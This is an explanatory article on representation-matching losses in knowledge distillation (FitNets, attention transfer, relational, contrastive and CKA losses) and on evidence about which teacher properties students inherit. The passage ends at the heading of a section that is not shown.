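# Representation-matching losses in knowledge distillation, and what students inherit from their teachers

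## Teachers, students and the losses that match their representations

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, usually for compression. A large network, or the average of several, performs well but takes too much compute to run, and a small network trained to imitate it often does better than the same network trained only on the original labels. In the simplest form, the student imitates the teacher's outputs. Many later methods also penalize the student when its internal activations, or the pattern of similarities among them, differ from the teacher's. Researchers disagree about how much of the teacher's behaviour the student acquires by matching those activations.

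### Imitating outputs

A classifier computes one score per class, the logits, and a final step, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities. Ordinary training compares those probabilities with the correct label and nothing else. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, pointed out that the probabilities of the wrong classes hold information too. A picture of a BMW has a very small chance of passing for a garbage truck, but a much larger one than of passing for a carrot, and ratios like these describe how the teacher generalizes. The difficulty is that a well-trained network is so confident that the ratios sit among tiny numbers with almost no effect on the loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided every logit $z_k$ by a temperature $\tau$ before the softmax:

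$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Suppose the teacher's logits for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 5, 2 and 0. At $\tau=1$ the probabilities are about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.006. At $\tau=4$ they are 0.57, 0.27 and 0.16: the order is the same, but the gap between truck and carrot is now large enough to train on. The student uses the same temperature during training and returns to $\tau=1$ afterwards. Its loss has the form

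$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \alpha\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(p^{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,p^{\text{student}}\right)$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when the two distributions coincide. The factor $\tau^2$ is there because the gradients of the softened term shrink roughly as $1/\tau^2$. In the limit of very high temperature, output distillation becomes a plain squared error between the two sets of logits, once each set has mean zero.

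On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 test errors, and a smaller one trained without regularization made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's outputs at a temperature of 20. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly, though only after they raised its bias for that class by an amount tuned on the test set. The teacher's outputs on other digits evidently contained a lot of information about what a 3 looks like.

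### Imitating representations

Hinton and colleagues treat the knowledge in a network as its learned mapping from inputs to outputs, regardless of its weights. In *Contrastive Representation Distillation*, Tian, Krishnan and Isola (2019) objected that matching output probabilities ignores important structural knowledge in the teacher. To capture that structure, one picks a layer in each network, runs the same $n$ inputs through both and records the activations. Each network's activations form a matrix called its representation, $T$ for the teacher and $S$ for the student, with rows $t_i$ and $s_i$ for the $i$-th input. These inputs are the matching data, and the loss directly constrains the student only on them.

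The oldest of the standard losses compares the rows themselves. Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014), in *FitNets*, wanted to train students that were thinner but deeper than their teachers, which ordinary training handled badly. Since a thin layer has fewer units than a wide one, they added a projector $r$, a learned map from the student's activations to the teacher's dimension, and minimized

$$L_{\text{hint}}=\tfrac12\,\|t_i-r(s_i)\|^2 .$$

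In their CIFAR-10 experiment (small colour photographs in ten classes), the student's eleventh layer had to predict the teacher's second. The student reached 91.61% accuracy with about 2.5 million parameters, against 90.18% for a teacher with about 9 million. The student must represent enough information for the projector to rebuild the teacher's activations. It can choose its own coordinates, keep additional information that the projector discards, and represent faintly a direction that is large in the teacher, because the projector can amplify it. *Knowledge Distillation Through Geometry-Aware Representational Alignment* (Bhattarai, Amjad and colleagues, 2025) makes this last freedom precise for linear projectors. Even a loss of zero does not guarantee that the two networks have the same inner products between inputs, unless the projector is orthogonal (roughly a rotation) or the student's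 activations lie in directions whose length the projector preserves.

Attention transfer compares something much coarser. In an image network each layer holds many channels, and each channel is a grid of activations over the picture. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Paying More Attention to Attention*, squared the activations, summed them over the channels to get a single map $Q$ of where activity is strong, and added the distance between the normalized maps to the label loss:

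$$L_{\text{AT}}=\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{\text{layers}}\left\|\frac{Q_S}{\|Q_S\|_2}-\frac{Q_T}{\|Q_T\|_2}\right\|_2$$

Attention transfer requires the student to be active in the same places as the teacher, in the same proportions. It does not constrain which channels are active, the signs of their activations, or the overall strength. A student could therefore, in principle, satisfy this loss while computing quite different features at each location. Even so, attention transfer gave lower error than matching the full activations in all four CIFAR-10 teacher-student pairings that Zagoruyko and Komodakis tried.

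Relational losses drop the individual activations altogether and compare how each network arranges the inputs relative to one another. *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) treats them as a family of their own beside output and feature distillation. In the distance version by Park, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Relational Knowledge Distillation*, the loss is

$$L_{\text{dist}}=\sum_{i\neq j}\ell\!\left(\frac{\|t_i-t_j\|}{\mu_T},\,\frac{\|s_i-s_j\|}{\mu_S}\right)$$

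where $\mu$ is the mean distance within the batch and $\ell$ is the Huber loss, quadratic for small differences and linear for large ones. A companion loss compares the angles formed by triples of inputs. Distances fix a cloud of points up to rotation, reflection and shift, and dividing by the mean removes the scale as well, so a student at zero loss holds a copy of the teacher's cloud that it may have turned, moved or resized. No projector is necessary, since a distance is a single number whatever the width of the layer.

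Tung and Mori (2019), in *Similarity-Preserving Knowledge Distillation*, used inner products instead of distances. For a batch of $b$ inputs they formed the Gram matrix $TT^\top$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the inner product of $t_i$ and $t_j$, scaled each row to length one to obtain $G_T$, did the same for the student, and minimized

$$L_{\text{SP}}=\frac{1}{b^2}\,\|G_T-G_S\|_F^2$$

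with $\|\cdot\|_F$ the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. The student must call the same pairs of inputs similar and dissimilar. It may rotate its activations or multiply them all by one constant. Unlike the distance loss, this one does react to a shift, because adding the same vector to every row changes the inner products.

Contrastive representation distillation, the method of Tian and colleagues, turns matching into a recognition problem. In the form that Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) give in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, the student's activation for an input should have a high inner product with the teacher's activation for the same input and a low one with the teacher's activations for $N$ inputs from other classes:

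$$L_{\text{CRD}}=-\log h(s_i,t_i)-\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\bigl(1-h(s_i,t_j)\bigr),\qquad h(s,t)=\frac{e^{s\cdot t/\tau}}{e^{s\cdot t/\tau}+N/M}$$

Here $M$ is the size of the training set. Minimizing the loss raises a lower bound on the mutual information between the two representations, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A larger $N$ tightens the bound. The student's activations must point towards the teacher's strongly enough to pick out the right partner, but they need not be equal. Because no negative pair in this version comes from within a class, the loss penalizes a student only slightly for blurring the differences between two cats.

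### CKA by hand

The last loss began as a measuring instrument. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centered kernel alignment, or CKA, to find out which layers of different networks correspond, and *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) still counts it among the most widely used measures of its kind. One first subtracts from each unit its mean over the inputs. Then, in the linear version,

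$$\mathrm{CKA}(T,S)=\frac{\|S^\top T\|_F^2}{\|T^\top T\|_F\;\|S^\top S\|_F}$$

CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centred Gram matrices, flattened into vectors, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Bhattarai and colleagues write the loss as $1-\mathrm{CKA}$. *Feature Structure Distillation with Centered Kernel Alignment in BERT Transferring* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses $-\log \mathrm{CKA}$ to train small language models.

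Take four inputs and two units in each network. The numbers are invented.

| Input | Teacher, raw | Teacher, centred | Student, centred | Student, turned by 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (4, 1) | (2, −1) | (1, −1) | (√2, 0) |
| dog | (4, 3) | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, √2) |
| car | (0, 1) | (−2, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −√2) |
| truck | (0, 3) | (−2, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−√2, 0) |

In both networks the first unit separates animals from vehicles and the second separates the smaller item from the larger. The teacher makes the animal–vehicle difference twice as large as the size difference, and the student makes them equal. The three products are

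$$S^\top T=\begin{pmatrix}8&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\quad T^\top T=\begin{pmatrix}16&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\quad S^\top S=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}$$

so the numerator is $8^2+4^2=80$, the denominator is $\sqrt{272}\times\sqrt{32}\approx 93.3$, and CKA is about 0.86.

The last column shows the student's activations rotated by 45 degrees. Neither unit separates animals from vehicles any more. One now separates cat from truck, and the other separates dog from car. But the inner products between inputs do not change: cat with itself gives 2, cat with dog 0, cat with car 0, and cat with truck −2. CKA depends on the student only through those products, so it is still 0.86. Multiplying all the student's activations by ten also leaves CKA unchanged, because its numerator and denominator both grow a hundredfold.

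Doubling only the student's first unit, however, turns the student into an exact copy of the centred teacher and raises CKA to 1. A projector could do the same doubling, so the FitNets loss on these centred activations can already be zero before the doubling, when $1-\mathrm{CKA}$ is 0.14. Kornblith and colleagues deliberately made CKA sensitive to uneven stretching, even though the next layer's weights can undo any invertible linear map. One reason is that a score that ignored all such maps would give the same value for every full-rank representation in which the layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. The other is that gradient descent learns faster along large directions than along small ones, so the relative size of directions affects what a network learns next.

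A student with a CKA of exactly 1 has the teacher's centred similarity structure on the matching data, up to an overall scale factor. A lower score guarantees less, because high-variance directions dominate it and the student can lose a small feature that the output depends on while the score barely drops. Jung and colleagues note that a loss computed within batches compares only inputs that fall in the same batch. With 50,000 images in batches of 128, one pass covers about 0.25% of all pairs, although reshuffling brings new pairs together on later passes.

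### Why a gain in accuracy settles little

Researchers rarely train a student on a matching loss alone. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Centered Kernel Alignment in Knowledge Distillation*, write the general recipe as

$$L=L_{\text{label}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{output}}+\beta\,L_{\text{feature}}$$

and most methods are a special case of it with one weight set to zero. Romero and colleagues ran the stages one after the other instead, matching the middle layer first and then distilling outputs through the whole network. Park and colleagues did drop the label loss when they trained networks for image retrieval, where distances between inputs are the whole product. For classification they warned against using relational losses alone at the softmax layer, because there the individual output values matter.

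A better score for the combined loss can therefore have several causes. The matching term may pass on something the teacher knows. It may also act as a general regularizer, or make a deep student easier to optimize, and a different target might then have served as well. The published numbers do not separate these. The comparison that Zhou and colleagues report on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with a hundred classes, includes the following test accuracies in percent:

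| Training of the student | ResNet-110 → ResNet-20 | VGG-13 → MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 69.06 | 64.60 |
| Output distillation | 70.67 | 67.37 |
| FitNets | 68.99 | 64.14 |
| Attention transfer | 70.22 | 59.40 |
| Relational (distances and angles) | 69.25 | 64.52 |
| Similarity-preserving | 70.04 | 66.30 |
| Contrastive | 71.46 | 69.73 |
| CKA on features | 71.49 | 68.97 |
| *Teacher* | *74.31* | *74.64* |

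Output distillation alone beats four of the six matching losses in both columns, and attention transfer lowers MobileNetV2's accuracy by five points. On CIFAR-10, however, Tung and Mori found that their similarity-preserving loss beat output distillation in all five pairings they tried, so the ranking depends on the setting. Whether combining losses helps can also depend on the teacher. For one student, Zagoruyko and Komodakis measured an error of 7.93% with attention transfer, 7.41% with output distillation and 7.51% with both. With a different teacher for the same student, the combination had the lowest error of the three.

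To isolate the matching term, an experimenter has to hold the other loss terms fixed and vary the teacher. The cleanest way is to replace the teacher with a control target that is shuffled, random or trivial. If the student improves just as much with the control, the teacher's content did not cause the improvement.

### Four things a student might inherit

Accuracy is also the wrong measure of inheritance because it compares the student with the labels, not with the teacher. On familiar inputs, the natural measure is fidelity, the share of test inputs on which student and teacher predict the same class, whether or not that class is correct. Two networks that are each 90% accurate can agree on every input if they make identical errors, or on as few as 80% if their errors never overlap. Any two good classifiers will agree often, so fidelity is informative only when compared with the agreement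 between the teacher and a student of the same design trained without the teacher. Jung and colleagues report a measure of this kind, the rate at which the student restores the teacher's predictions, alongside the usual task scores.

Agreement on unfamiliar inputs is a harder test, because the loss never compared the two networks on such inputs. Ojha and colleagues distilled students on ImageNet photographs, then counted how often student and teacher predicted the same class for sketches and stylized pictures. They counted matches whether or not the predictions were correct. Agreement therefore differs from out-of-distribution generalization, which is the student's own accuracy on such inputs and can improve without the student agreeing with its teacher more often.

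Shared mistakes are better evidence of inheritance than shared correct answers, because a student can learn the correct answers from the labels. One can therefore measure agreement on only the inputs that the teacher gets wrong. Ojha and colleagues used adversarial images, which are pictures with small changes computed to make a particular network fail. They built the images against the teacher, kept the ones that fooled it, and recorded how often those also fooled the distilled student and an independent one. They then repeated the test with images built against an unrelated network, to check that distillation had not just made the student easier to fool in general.

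A network's capacity to learn later tasks may not show in its current outputs. Two networks that give identical answers now may differ in how quickly they learn new categories, because one has kept distinctions that the current task does not use. To measure this capacity, researchers can train a new output layer on the student's frozen activations, or fine-tune the whole network on a few examples, and then compare the result with the teacher and an undistilled student under the same procedure. The representation could matter most in its own right here, because the new output layer starts from the activations and not from the old predictions.

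There are three competing views of how matching a teacher's representation affects the student. The first is that a student that reproduces the representation also takes on much of the teacher's function, including its behaviour on new inputs. The second is that the student learns the teacher's function through its outputs, and that a matched representation does not determine what the later layers do with it. The third is that the additional loss improves students mainly by helping them train, and that they copy little from the teacher.

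The disagreement matters in practice when the teacher is a person or an animal brain. A person cannot supply logits for a million images, so researchers collect similarity judgments or brain recordings for a limited set of stimuli. They then train networks to match these data, hoping the networks will generalize and make errors as humans do. That hope is reasonable if matching representations also transfers function. Otherwise, a network can closely reproduce the human data on the experiment's stimuli and still make mistakes that no person would make.

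## The view that matching representations passes on the teacher's function

A network's earlier layers turn each input into a vector of activations, and the remaining layers (sometimes just the output head) turn that vector into an answer. Two inputs with nearly identical vectors will get nearly identical answers unless the remaining layers are very sensitive to small differences. The arrangement of the vectors therefore reflects how the network groups inputs. On this view, a student that copies the grouping also copies much of how the teacher generalizes.

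### Why the arrangement should matter

For a linear reader, the argument is exact. Suppose a researcher freezes the representation $T$ and fits an output head to labels $y$ by ridge regression, which minimizes the squared error plus a penalty $\lambda$ on the size of the weights. The prediction for a new input $x$ is

$$\hat y(x)=k(x)^\top\,(TT^\top+\lambda I)^{-1}\,y$$

where $k(x)$ lists the inner products between the activations for $x$ and those for the labelled inputs. The activations enter only through inner products. A student with the same inner products, on the new inputs as well as the labelled ones, would therefore make the same predictions after the same training, even if none of its units resembled any of the teacher's. This would hold for any labels, including those of tasks that neither network has met.

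The cat, dog, car and truck of the CKA example show the effect. If we label the cat +1 and the truck −1, the smallest weights that reproduce both labels on the teacher's centred activations are (0.4, −0.2). These weights give the dog a score of 0.6, so the label spreads from one animal to the other. On the student's activations, the weights are (0.5, −0.5) and the dog scores 0. Rotating the student's activations by 45 degrees changes the weights but not the dog's score. Doubling the student's first unit, which raised CKA from 0.86 to 1, raises the dog's score to 0.6. A CKA of 0.86 was evidently not enough for the student to reproduce this generalization.

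This result may not extend to real distillation, for two reasons. A matching loss constrains the student only on the matching data, so the two networks may represent a new input differently. Most readers also consist of several nonlinear layers with their own weights, so two readers can compute different functions from the same representation. A defender of the view would answer that a student cannot easily reproduce the teacher's arrangement of a large and varied set of inputs without learning similar features, and that readers trained on the same labels from the same arrangement should learn similar functions. Experiments are needed to show whether they do.

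### Properties that no loss term mentions

Ojha and colleagues provided the early evidence. They asked whether students acquire properties of the teacher that the loss does not directly measure. They compared output distillation with the FitNets loss on middle-layer features and the contrastive loss on penultimate-layer features. They tuned each method until it improved accuracy, and they averaged results over two runs. Every student also trained on the labels.

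Ojha and colleagues tested whether distilled students inherit the teacher's localization, meaning the part of a picture on which a classification depends. They used Grad-CAM, a visualization method that marks the pixels that contribute most to the score of a given class. For 5,000 ImageNet test images, they computed these maps for the teacher, a distilled student and an independently trained student, then counted how often the teacher's map was closer to the distilled student's than to the independent one's. Comparing two independent students in the same way gave about 50%, as expected. Output distillation and the contrastive loss both gave clearly more than 50% in two teacher-student pairings. The middle-layer loss also gave more than 50% in both, but by a smaller margin.

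The table gives the results of their tests of adversarial vulnerability and colour invariance, in percent of images.

| Test | No teacher | Outputs | FitNets, usually a middle layer | Contrastive, penultimate layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled by attacks on the teacher: ResNet-50 → ResNet-18 | 44.2 | 52.0 | 48.3 | 50.5 |
| VGG-19 → VGG-11 | 62.3 | 69.7 | 79.8 | 70.5 |
| VGG-19 → ResNet-18 | 36.2 | 43.0 | 47.7 | 49.0 |
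| Vision transformer → ResNet-18 | 21.9 | 21.6 | 23.3 | 23.5 |
| VGG-11 students, attacks on an unrelated network | 69.0 | 70.5 | 70.7 | 70.6 |
| Same class after a colour change: colour-trained teacher | 71.3 | 82.1 | 72.2 | 79.4 |
| Ordinary teacher | 71.3 | 74.0 | 72.4 | 71.3 |

The adversarial results favour feature matching. Of the images that fooled the teacher, 79.8% also fooled the VGG-11 student that matched a middle layer, compared with 62.3% for a student trained without a teacher. On images built to fool an unrelated network, the two students' rates differed by less than two percentage points, so distillation had not simply made the student easier to fool. The ResNet, a convolutional network, inherited almost none of the vulnerabilities of its vision transformer teacher, which has a very different architecture.

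Colour invariance, however, did not pass to the student trained to match the teacher's middle layer. Ojha and colleagues trained the teacher on pictures with randomly altered brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, after which it gave an original and an altered picture the same class 92.5% of the time. Among students trained without these alterations, output distillation raised this rate from 71.3% to 82.1%, and the contrastive loss raised it to 79.4%. The middle-layer student reached 72.2%, and 72.4% when its teacher had no colour training, so its small gain did not come from the teacher's invariance. Random crops gave the same result. When two crops each covered 40% of a picture, the middle-layer student gave both crops the same class 61.1% of the time, compared with 61.3% for the student without a teacher and 66.1% for the output-distilled student.

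Ojha and colleagues suspected that the choice of layer mattered, because when the loss matches only a middle layer, the student's later layers can still work differently from the teacher's. Colour agreement rose when they matched a deeper layer. But matching a deep layer was not enough to transfer every property. One teacher was trained to classify by shape and had a shape bias of about 0.81, where 0 means pure reliance on texture. Heavily weighted output distillation raised the student's shape bias from 0.21 to 0.50 but lowered its accuracy by almost nine points. The contrastive loss, applied at the penultimate layer, raised shape bias only to 0.25.

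In an experiment on handwritten digits by Ojha and colleagues, students classified images more like their teacher after feature matching than after output distillation. The teacher had trained on plain digits, digits on coloured backgrounds and digits pasted over photographs, while the students trained only on plain digits. Teacher and student shared an architecture, and feature matching used the last convolutional layer. Accuracy on coloured digits was 72.9% without a teacher, 91.8% with output distillation and 97.1% with feature matching. The researchers also drew planes through triples of images and measured how far teacher and student divided each plane into the same classes. On coloured digits, the overlap was 0.42 without a teacher, 0.67 with output distillation and 0.80 with feature matching. On photographic backgrounds, feature matching gave greater overlap than output distillation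 (0.65 against 0.59) but lower accuracy (64.1% against 67.9%).

Results for ImageNet students were less consistent on unfamiliar pictures. For a ResNet-18 with a VGG-19 teacher, class agreement on sketches rose from 33.6% without a teacher to 37.6% with output distillation, 37.2% with the middle-layer loss and 40.5% with the contrastive loss. On silhouettes, agreement rose from 12.8% to 31.3% with output distillation and 37.8% with the contrastive loss, but fell to 10.0% with the middle-layer loss.

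These experiments show that students acquire specific habits of their teachers. They are weaker evidence that the habits are transmitted through representations, since a student trained on outputs acquired many of the same habits, and sometimes more of them. The two kinds of distillation are also hard to separate, because training on outputs can make representations more similar too. Ojha and colleagues measured CKA between a ResNet-50 and its ResNet-18 students and found that output distillation had made the students' internal layers more similar to the teacher's than middle-layer matching had. Output distillation does not always have this effect. In *OWLET* (2026), a video language model trained on the next-token probabilities of a fixed copy of itself moved closer to that copy in its outputs, but its hidden states kept a distinct similarity structure as measured by CKA.

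### Benchmark gains

Most papers that propose geometric losses report accuracy and leave shared errors and invariances aside. One recent proposal is the Procrustes distance, the distance that remains between two clouds of activations after the best possible rotation of one onto the other. Bhattarai and colleagues use a form of it that also works for layers of different widths:

$$d_P^2(T,S)=\mathrm{tr}(TT^\top)+\mathrm{tr}(SS^\top)-2\,\|S^\top T\|_*$$

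The last term is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of $S^\top T$. In the four-input example, the traces are 20 and 8 and the singular values are 8 and 4, which gives $20+8-2(8+4)=4$. The numerator of CKA is the sum of the squares of these singular values, so large directions count for more in CKA than in the Procrustes distance. If the Procrustes distance is zero, the inner products are identical.

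Bhattarai and colleagues distilled BERT-large, a language model with 24 layers, into a much shallower BERT. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical, the student scored 51.0 when it trained on labels alone and 51.5 when it also matched the teacher's outputs. Adding a CKA loss on one layer raised the score to 52.0, and adding a Procrustes loss instead raised it to 55.0. On an entailment task and a paraphrase task, CKA improved on training with labels and outputs by less than a point, and Procrustes improved on it by about two.

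They then distilled a language model of 13 billion parameters into one of 1.3 billion and scored its answers to instructions by their overlap with reference answers. On the largest of three test sets, students trained with CKA, Procrustes and a plain difference of Gram matrices scored 17.57, 17.59 and 17.60, against 15.50 for an output-distillation method, a result taken from an earlier paper. If the gain came from a faithful copy of the teacher's geometry, one would expect the losses that guarantee such a copy to score clearly higher than CKA, but they led by at most 0.03 points.

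In image classification, Zhou and colleagues used CKA losses to raise the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 69.8% to 72.3%, compared with 70.7% for ordinary output distillation. Their full method applies CKA to the logits as well as the features, so the gain cannot be attributed to feature matching alone. In object detection, the loss helped only when they cut the feature maps into patches and compared those. With the same teacher, the student's average precision rose from 37.4 to 40.3 with patches but fell to 36.4 without them. They attributed the drop to the very small batches used to train detectors.

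Task scores are weak evidence that a student has inherited its teacher's function, since they can rise even where the student departs from its teacher. Jung and colleagues report that their CKA-distilled students could outperform the teacher on some language tasks, and a student that scores higher than its teacher must disagree with it on at least some inputs. These papers also generally lack a control target.

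The opposite result doesn't count for much against the view either. When Bhattarai and colleagues removed the labels and the output term, the student scored about 11 on CoLA with either geometric loss. But a loss on a hidden layer sends no gradient to the layers after it, so the output head stayed untrained, and a poor score was almost certain whatever the representation contained. A fairer test would train the student's output head and then measure whether the teacher's representation had made that training more successful.

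### A lottery among pretraining seeds

The strongest case for the view comes from an experiment by Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They built an artificial world of 5,175 cities with known positions on a flat map and generated text about it, such as `dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728`. The text covers seven geometric tasks but never gives the cities' coordinates, so a network trained on it can form a map only from the stated relations. Yang and Park trained a small transformer (six layers, each 128 units wide) on this text 278 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data.

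Each network was then fine-tuned to take four cities and output the signed angle between the line from the first to the second and the line from the third to the fourth. Answers within 10 degrees counted as correct. In each training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world. The test examples mixed the two groups, so a network could do well on them only if it could combine its knowledge of the two regions. Guessing scores 0.06, and always giving the most common angle scores 0.10. Yang and Park counted only scores above 0.205 as generalization, a threshold just above the best score of networks whose pretraining text had never related the two regions.

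The final pretraining losses of the 278 networks were all within a 5% band, but their scores on mixed examples ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and 216 of them did not pass the threshold. Most had learned the task well within each region, with a median accuracy of 0.89. Pretraining loss was a poor guide to the scores on mixed examples, since only two of the 27 networks with the lowest loss scored 0.30 or more. Small differences in loss did not explain the spread either. When Yang and Park compared 266 of the networks, each taken when it first reached the same held-out loss, the scores still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45. The fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed, which accounted for 74% of the variance in a random sample of 43 networks, each fine-tuned ten times.

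Yang and Park first tested whether a better representation would help by supplying the correct one. They used a learned linear map to turn each city's true coordinates into a vector of 128 numbers. They added this vector to the network's activations at the city's last character, at the input of every layer after the first, during both pretraining and fine-tuning. The score on mixed examples rose from 0.17 to 0.90. As a control, they shuffled the coordinates among the cities, so that each city still had its own consistent vector but the map was wrong. These networks still reached 0.87 within the regions but scored 0.17 on mixed examples, the same as without the added vectors. The improvement therefore depended on the correct geometry, since giving each city a distinct vector was not enough.

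### Copying a good seed into a poor one

Injected coordinates come from outside the network. To test whether one network's learned representation would do the same for another, Yang and Park took one of the three best networks as the teacher and two poor ones as students. The loss is the squared distance between activations after the fifth of the six layers:

$$L_{\text{RD}}=\|h_5(x;\theta)-h_5(x;\theta_{\text{teacher}})\|^2$$

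All the networks have the same width, so no projector is necessary. In the first stage, the student continues its ordinary pretraining with this loss added, on text without a single example of the angle task. In the second stage, it learns the angle task within the two regions while the loss stays on. The teacher remains frozen in its pretrained state throughout and never trains on the angle task. For comparison, Yang and Park matched the teacher's next-character probabilities on the same text, for the same number of steps. The scores on mixed examples were:

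| Training of the student | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Output distillation | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Output distillation at five times the weight | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| First stage, then plain fine-tuning | 0.20, falling to 0.13 | 0.10 |
| First stage, then a loss towards the student's own recent state | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Both stages with the teacher's representation | 0.28 | 0.27 |

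Output distillation brought the students' outputs closer to the teacher's. Divergence from the teacher fell from 0.060 to 0.026 for student A and from 0.095 to 0.021 for student B, and agreement on the next character rose from 0.81 to 0.83 for A and 0.84 for B. But the students did not gain the capacity to generalize. Yang and Park conclude that a representation can transmit this capacity when outputs cannot. In Han's experiments, however, function followed the outputs rather than the features.

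The comparison is narrow. Agreement of 0.84 is short of a complete copy of the teacher's outputs. The matched outputs also covered only the old tasks, so the experiment tests whether a student acquires the teacher's capacity to learn something new, not whether it takes on the teacher's present behaviour. Even that capacity was fragile, since most of the gain disappeared when Yang and Park switched the loss off for fine-tuning. Both students needed the teacher's activations as a target to the end. The results for the partial procedures each come from a single run, but they all agree in direction.

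The shuffled coordinates were part of the injection test. The distillation test has no shuffled teacher, but it has two other controls. In the first, distilling each student towards its own pretrained activations left both students below the threshold, so holding the representation in place did not help. In the second, Yang and Park distilled 274 of the networks, one at a time, into the same poor student. The student's score correlated with the teacher's at $r=0.70$, which accounts for about half the variance, and the best teachers raised its score from 0.07 to as much as 0.32.

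The teacher's score in that correlation comes from regularized fine-tuning, in which a penalty keeps a network's layer-5 activations close to their own recent values. In a shorter test with 29 teachers and three students, the gains did not rise with the teachers' scores under plain fine-tuning ($r=-0.21$). Yang and Park explain that plain fine-tuning reshapes the representation, so a plain score reflects the damage as well as the original quality. This fits their finding that networks that generalized well had changed less during plain fine-tuning. But using the regularized score means that a "good" teacher here is one that learns well under much the same constraint as the student. All 274 teachers raised the student's score at least slightly, so some of the improvement may not depend on the teacher's quality.

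Another experiment is harder to explain by regularization. Yang and Park pretrained networks on text in which no statement related a city in the Americas to one elsewhere. These networks formed two separate maps, and none of 30 runs passed the threshold. After additional training on statements that linked the regions, 25 more runs also failed. Representation distillation from a teacher with a joint map raised one such student to 0.32. Output distillation left it at 0.08, even though it cut the student-teacher divergence from 0.275 to 0.020. The fine-tuning examples never mixed the regions, so the link between the two maps had to come from the teacher's activations.

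### The same test in Pythia

Yang and Park repeated the experiment with Pythia, a family of public language models, using the 160-million and 410-million-parameter sizes, each of which is available with ten pretraining seeds. They invented 400 people, 60 cities and 20 countries. The fine-tuning text gave each person's city and each city's country, and for 240 of the people it also included a question about which country they lived in. They then tested the models on the same question for the other 160 people, which required combining two facts learned separately. Chance was 0.05, and the models scored zero before fine-tuning.

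At 160 million parameters, the weakest seed scored 0.222 after plain fine-tuning. Matching a strong seed's activations at layer 10 of 12 raised this to 0.403. A control that used the same loss but targeted the student's own original activations reached 0.256 at layer 10. All four distilled runs beat all four control runs. Matching layer 2 added nothing beyond the control, but Yang and Park used a loss weight of 0.5 there and 1.0 at layer 10, so this comparison can't separate the effect of depth from that of weight.

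The larger model allows a cleaner reading. Yang and Park combined two teachers, two weak students, three layers and three weights, with four runs for each combination. At a weight of 0.1, the mean scores were:

| Student and matched layer (of 24) | Teacher A | Teacher B | Own activations (control) | Plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1, layer 16 | 0.394 | 0.388 | 0.355 | 0.278 |
| Student 1, layer 20 | 0.467 | 0.539 | 0.381 | 0.278 |
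| Student 1, layer 22 | 0.494 | 0.562 | 0.417 | 0.278 |
| Student 2, layer 16 | 0.455 | 0.445 | 0.467 | 0.370 |
| Student 2, layer 20 | 0.523 | 0.511 | 0.358 | 0.370 |
| Student 2, layer 22 | 0.542 | 0.497 | 0.361 | 0.370 |

The control runs also produced much of student 1's gain at layer 16 and all of student 2's, so those gains owed little to the teacher. At layers 20 and 22, every distilled run beat every control run in 22 of the 24 combinations. Weights between 0.05 and 0.2 gave similar results. In an earlier trial at layers 8 and 12, with weights of 0.5 and 2.0, distillation never beat the control, and at layer 12 with the higher weight it did real harm (0.28 against 0.40). Yang and Park chose the deeper layers and lower weights after that trial. Output distillation raised next-token agreement to 92–96% by the end of fine-tuning and left accuracy on the test people close to the plain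 result.

The transfer worked at layers followed by only a few others: one in the city model and two to four in the successful Pythia runs. This agrees with the effect of depth on colour invariance that Ojha and colleagues found, but it leaves open how far matching an earlier layer constrains what the rest of the network does.

### How far the result goes

Yang and Park describe their findings as mostly synthetic. Their largest model has 410 million parameters, and they do not know whether the lottery or the remedy exists in large-scale pretraining. They also stress that the transfer is partial, with students scoring about 0.28 and networks given the true coordinates scoring 0.90. The two experiments were not matched, because the injection test, which supplied the coordinates, used a separate implementation with different pretraining tasks and mixed some of the old data into fine-tuning.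 The gap is still large, and the teacher was in the group that scored at least 0.40.

Without a projector, the squared error fixes each unit's activation as well as the distances between cities' representations, so the student's last layer receives activations in the teacher's coordinates. A relational loss such as CKA would not fix those coordinates. Training a student to match a rotated copy of the teacher's activations would show whether the geometry alone is enough to pass on the teacher's function, but none of the reported controls does this.

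Finally, Yang and Park could not identify which property of a good representation leads to better generalization after fine-tuning. They computed summaries of the layer-5 geometry for all 278 networks, including its effective dimension, the distance between the two regions, and how well a map fitted to one region predicted positions in the other. None correlated with generalization after plain fine-tuning more strongly than 0.16. A linear probe for the correct angle, applied to the pretrained networks before any fine-tuning, did better, correlating at 0.64 with the regularized score. But the tenth of networks it ranked highest still left out 8 of the 15 that generalized best.

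## The view that function passes through outputs, not features

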